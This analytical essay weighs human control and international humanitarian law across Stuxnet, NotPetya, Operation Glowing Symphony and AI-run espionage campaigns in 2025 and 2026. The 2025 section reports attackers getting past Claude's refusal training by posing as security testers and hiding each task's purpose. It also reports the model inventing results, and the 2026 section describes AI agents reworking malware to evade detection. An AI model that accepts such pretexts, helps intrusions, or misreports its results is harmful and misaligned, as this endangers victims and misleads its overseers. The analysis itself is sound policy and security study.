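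The developers aimed the payload precisely. Engineers at the security company Symantec, who took the worm apart, inferred that the developers had obtained the plant's design documents and tested the worm on a replica, and that five to ten core developers might have needed six months. They labeled this speculation. They were more confident that the worm carried all its sabotage functions because the computer it had to reach probably had no internet connection. The developers therefore had to make the final targeting decision themselves, since nobody could correct the payload once it was inside the plant.

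They were much less careful about where the worm spread. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten initial ones at five organizations, all with a presence in Iran. By late September 2010, it had counted about 100,000 infected machines in over 155 countries. About 60% were in Iran, which leaves roughly 40,000 elsewhere. The count covers only machines that could contact the attackers' server, so it misses any in closed networks.

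The New York Times' sources blamed a programming error for the worm's escape from the Natanz plant, while Symantec blamed the developers' decision to give it so many ways to spread. Symantec's explanation fits the evidence better, because the earliest known version could spread in only one way and later versions had several. An error may have made the spread worse, but the Times' sources were officials who had a reason to blame an error rather than a deliberate choice.

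The developers did limit the spread in some ways. For example, a copy on a USB stick deleted itself after infecting three machines. But this didn't cap the total number of infections. If every infected machine passed the worm to one new stick, and every stick infected three more machines, one infection would lead to about 59,000 new ones in the tenth round alone (3¹⁰). To cap the total, the copies would have needed a shared count of infections, or would have had to stop working much sooner.

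The well-known expiry date also didn't cover all of the worm's means of spreading. Securelist's *The Day The Stuxnet Died* explains that on June 24, 2012, the worm stopped copying itself to USB sticks. Another means of spreading had stopped working a year earlier, and a third had a cutoff in January 2030. The 2012 date came three years and a day after the first known infection and nearly two years after the worm became public. Securelist thinks the attackers probably meant to retire or replace the worm by then, so the date looks more like part of a replacement schedule than a safeguard for bystanders.

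People also had chances to reconsider, because Stuxnet was released more than once. Symantec identified waves in June 2009, March 2010 and April 2010. The time between finishing a version and its first infection ranged from 12 hours to 28 days, so whoever approved each wave could have used fairly recent intelligence. By the second wave, they could also have asked how far the first had spread.

Within days of the escape, Obama met Vice President Joe Biden and CIA director Leon Panetta in the White House Situation Room and asked, "Should we shut this thing down?", according to The Irish Times' *Obama 'sped up' Iran cyberattacks*. They let it continue, and two new versions hit the plant in the following weeks. This chronology is hard to reconcile with Symantec's findings. By February 2011, Symantec had found only three variants, the last completed in April 2010, before the worm became public.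 Either the new versions never reached Symantec, or the officials remembered the order of events imprecisely.

If the account is broadly right, the meeting was the last point at which anyone could make an informed decision about whether the operation justified the spread. The president knew that the worm had escaped, and he could refuse to release more versions, but he had limited power over the copies already at large. The worm could fetch new code from a server and included a routine for removing itself, so operators might have been able to clean up machines with an internet connection. The payload did nothing on most of those machines. The copies that could do damage were in the plant, where operators probably couldn't reach them. It is not publicly known whether anyone tried to remove the copies outside the plant.

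Stuxnet's payload reportedly put nearly 1,000 of Iran's roughly 5,000 operating centrifuges out of action for a time, and there is no public evidence that it damaged equipment anywhere else. An assessor who looked only at the payload would call Stuxnet one of the best-controlled tools of its kind. But it also spread to machines belonging to tens of thousands of owners, who had to remove it, and no person had decided to put it on any of those machines.

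IHL probably did not apply when the operation began, because the United States and Israel were not openly at war with Iran. Experts disagree about whether the sabotage was serious enough to start an armed conflict by itself. If it was, destroying centrifuges would count as an attack under every published reading of Rule 92.

### NotPetya

On June 27, 2017, a program that looked like ransomware began disabling computers at companies across Ukraine. It demanded payment to unlock files, but paying could not restore them. The attackers had released it through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program, so customers' computers installed it as a routine update. It then spread through connected company networks to others, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drugmaker Merck and a hospital group in Pennsylvania. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser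 until 2018, estimated the total losses at about $10 billion, a figure nobody has audited.

On February 15, 2018, the British government blamed the Russian military for the attack, and the White House did the same within hours. Russia denied responsibility. Britain criticized both the tool's "indiscriminate design" and its "reckless release". It said the main targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and attributed the damage elsewhere in Europe, and in Russia itself, to the design. The White House called the attack part of an effort to destabilize Ukraine.

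The design was certainly at fault. NotPetya had nothing like Stuxnet's target description. It damaged almost any suitable computer it could reach, usually within about an hour of arriving. Researchers found no channel through which an operator could have stopped it, and even with one, an hour would have been too short to review thousands of machines.

For companies outside the target country, the harm from Stuxnet and NotPetya depended more on how precise the payload was than on how contained the spread was. Stuxnet spread at least as widely as NotPetya but did little on most machines beyond copying itself. The security company ESET found about three-quarters of its NotPetya detections in Ukraine, a higher share than Symantec found in Iran for Stuxnet. The two shares are not strictly comparable, because ESET could only see its own customers' machines.

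The people who released NotPetya could also have chosen differently. ESET's researchers found that the attackers' earlier access to the tax program let them read the official identification number of each company using it. They could have used those numbers to identify the organizations they had reached and single out a government ministry, for example. Instead, they sent the worm to customers generally. It is hard to excuse the release as an uninformed decision, since the attackers had already built a way to identify the organizations.

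The commanders' intent is much less clear, and the judgment about control depends on it. If they wanted to damage anyone who did business in Ukraine, the worm did roughly what they wanted in Ukraine. They would then have controlled much of an attack that was unlawful because of its aim, like an artillery officer who accurately shells a market. If they wanted to hit only Ukrainian banks, power companies and ministries, they lost control as soon as they released the worm. ESET thought the attackers had underestimated how far it would spread. The damage to Russian companies supports this, though it doesn't show that the attackers regretted the damage to anyone else.

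In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over NotPetya and other operations, accusing four of them of developing parts of the NotPetya malware. A war crimes prosecutor would have struggled to show that a developer had decided on an attack, but these were ordinary charges of computer crime and fraud, which cover people who help build a tool as part of a conspiracy. No court has tried the officers, so the charges remain allegations. They also include little about who above the officers approved the operation, or with what limits.

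IHL probably applied if Russia released NotPetya as part of its conflict with Ukraine, which the ICC prosecutor's office was already treating as an international armed conflict in 2016. Governments could still disagree about whether NotPetya, the most expensive cyber operation in history, was an attack. Maersk had to reinstall about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers. Costa Rica and France would probably count that as an attack, but on Israel's narrower reading, the rules on attacks might not cover NotPetya.

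### Operation Glowing Symphony

In November 2016, US Cyber Command set out to disrupt the Islamic State's media operation, which was publishing propaganda from servers in several countries. Its task force ARES, created that May, carried out the work. Cyber Command later released heavily redacted orders and assessments under freedom of information law, and the National Security Archive at George Washington University published them. Some participants also described the operation to the American broadcaster NPR in 2019.

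Much of the control came before anyone accessed a server. The task force found that most of the Islamic State's media network depended on about ten core accounts and servers. Some of the servers also held other people's files, and participants recalled having to persuade senior officials that they could remove the group's material and leave the rest alone. Deeks also recounts weeks of argument over warning the host countries. The officials who approved the operation therefore considered particular servers and particular foreign governments, unlike the general in the rail case.

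On the night, teams of operators worked through the accounts, deleting material and locking the group's members out, while colleagues crossed targets off a large sheet of paper on the wall. The operation did not rely on a self-spreading tool, so the number of machines it could affect did not grow unobserved. If an operator had opened an account and found a hospital's records, they could have stopped before deleting anything. The last informed point for each target was therefore very close to the effect.

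This kind of control depended on the targets being reachable over the internet and few enough for people to handle. Operators could not have run Stuxnet this way against a computer with no connection. The approvals were also slow. In its assessment after 120 days, Cyber Command claimed success against the group's media work, but the documents also describe serious difficulty coordinating with other agencies. Some officials told reporters that the effects were short-lived because the group restored its material or moved it elsewhere.

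Close human control also doesn't prove that the operation spared civilians. The redactions hide most of the targets, so outsiders cannot check whether the operators deleted any civilian files. Human operators make mistakes too, and may repeat one across several accounts if they all work from the same faulty list, though they have a chance to notice it after the first account.

The United States was in an armed conflict with the Islamic State, so IHL applied. The relevant rules were mainly those of customary law, because the enemy was an armed group, and they include duties of distinction and precaution similar to those in Additional Protocol I. But most governments would probably not regard deleting propaganda files as an attack, since it harmed only data. The law on attacks may therefore have required little supervision of this operation, although it was the best supervised of the four.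 Diplomatic risk, intelligence agencies' fear of losing sources and the rules for presidential approval probably slowed the operation more than that law did.

### The AI-run espionage campaign of 2025

The group behind the espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) lists technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets, and confirms a handful of successful intrusions.

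Anthropic attributes 80–90% of the tactical work to AI and estimates that people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. In its shorter public summary, it adds that people had to step in at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points per hacking campaign". The summary originally claimed that the AI had made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this a day later to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

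These figures are best read as rough estimates. Anthropic inferred them from the pace and volume of requests and could see only the group's use of Claude, so it could not count meetings, research or work with other software. In its two worked examples, the AI ran for one to six hours and a person spent 2 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. Review therefore took about 3% of the combined time using the shortest times and about 5% using the longest. The higher figure of 10–20% presumably includes work such as choosing targets and building the system.

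People kept substantial decisions. They chose the targets and approved the move from studying a network to breaking into it, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of data to take. If each of the 30 targets counts as its own campaign, four to six decisions per campaign would total 120 to 180. The true number was probably lower, because most of the intrusions failed and would not have reached the later stages. A small team could manage even 180 decisions, which is far fewer than the thousands of approvals that wear reviewers down.

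Some approvals came late, however. In one of Anthropic's examples, the AI copied account details from a database, set up lasting access for the intruders and sorted the material by value before a person looked at anything. The person then approved what to take. Setting up the access had already altered the victim's system, and nobody had approved that step.

The reviewers also depended on the AI's own account of what it had found. Claude often overstated its results and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work. An operator who approved the next step based on such a report could have refused but lacked the facts. Anthropic says the group had to validate all the claimed results carefully, which suggests that the operators learned the reports were unreliable and spent more time checking them than the minutes counted as formal review.

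Responsibility for the design was unusually split between the group and Anthropic. The group built the system that broke each intrusion into small tasks and passed them to the model, but Anthropic had built the model and trained it to refuse this kind of work. The operators got around that training by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests and by hiding the wider purpose of each task. A limit that depends on a model identifying the purpose of its tasks can fail in this way.

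Anthropic could also cut off the group's access to its model, because every request went through its servers. The developers of Stuxnet and NotPetya seem to have had no such power after release. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them over about ten days. The group's commanders had therefore chosen a tool that a foreign company could switch off. A state planning a destructive operation would probably avoid that by running a model on its own computers, which would remove an outside check.

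Copying data is not an attack under Rule 92, and the campaign had no known link to an armed conflict, so IHL almost certainly did not govern it. The case still shows where people can keep control over a mostly automated operation. If the final step had been to wipe the databases, the same system could have paused at the same point for the same operator's approval. The operator would then have been deciding whether to cause damage, and a false report from the AI could have led them to wipe the wrong company's records.

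It is unclear who authorized the campaign, whether anyone above the operators set limits, and what happened to the access the group obtained. Anthropic did find signs that the group passed it to other teams. If one of those teams later used it for sabotage, that would require a new decision, which the approvals for espionage would not cover.

### Fewer approvals in 2026

Later operations left people with less to approve. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group whose methods and targets are consistent with Russian state espionage. The group targeted more than 20 organizations, many of them connected with Ukraine's government, armed forces and drone suppliers. AI agents monitored whether security products detected the group's malware. When it was detected, the agents rewrote it until it no longer was, then prepared the new version for use. People stepped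 in mainly to revise the agents' instructions.

This complicates the idea that release is always a human act, because a person released the first version but software rebuilt and redeployed the later ones. Tattersall and Copeland would probably not require a new legal review for such changes if the target and effect stayed the same, and by that reasoning the original approval could still cover the later versions. But whoever gave it would have to accept in advance whatever side effects those versions had, without seeing the versions themselves.

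The group also reached some of its targets through companies that run hotel Wi-Fi, which exposed other guests' data. This exposure resulted from the choice of route, much as Stuxnet's spread did, and an assessor who looked only at the final list of victims would miss it. IHL applied to the conflict because Russia and Ukraine were at war, but the espionage was not an attack under IHL.

On November 16, 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported what its analysts believe is the first intrusion run by AI from start to finish. Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, explains that the system found and exploited weaknesses without human involvement or approval at any stage. The victims appear to have included French media, entertainment and education websites. Google did not name a state or group. It attributed the attack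 to Russian speakers based on Russian-language comments in the code, which is thin evidence because anyone can add such comments.

Even there, people made decisions. One file contained instructions for entering the keys that gave the system access to AI models, so somebody had to set it up and start it. But the system had none of the four to six pauses at which the operators of the 2025 campaign could have changed their minds, so only design and release were left to assess, as with the rail tool.

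### The verdicts

In the table, "strong" means that people at that decision point had the relevant information, could change the result and appear to have used that power. "Weak" means that they lacked the information or the power, or had both but made little use of them. For the 2025 campaign, the payload is the copying of data.

| | Stuxnet | NotPetya | Glowing Symphony | 2025 AI-run campaign |
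|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authorization | Strong, if the unnamed officials are right | Unknown | Strong: officials considered particular servers and host countries | Unknown above the operators |
| Design | Strong for the target, weak for the spread | Weak: no real target description | Strong: a short list of accounts and servers | Partial: built-in pauses, but an unreliable model |
| Release | Partial: chosen starting points, and several chances to reconsider | Weak: sent to a supplier's customers generally | Strong: operators started each action | Strong: people chose each target |
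| Propagation | Weak: about 100,000 machines in over 155 countries | Weak: nobody could limit or recall it | No self-spreading tool to control | Partial: people approved major steps, and AI did the rest |
| Payload | Strong: no known damage to other plants | Weak: damaged almost any suitable computer | Strong: people carried out each deletion | Partial: people approved what to take, after AI had copied and sorted much of it |
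| Did IHL apply? | Probably not at the start; disputed afterwards | Probably, if Russia released it as part of the conflict; states may dispute that it was an attack | Yes, but probably not an attack on most views | Almost certainly not |
| Main unknown | Whether anyone knowingly accepted the wide spread beforehand | How far the commanders wanted it to go | Whether operators deleted civilian files | Who ordered it, and who has the access now |
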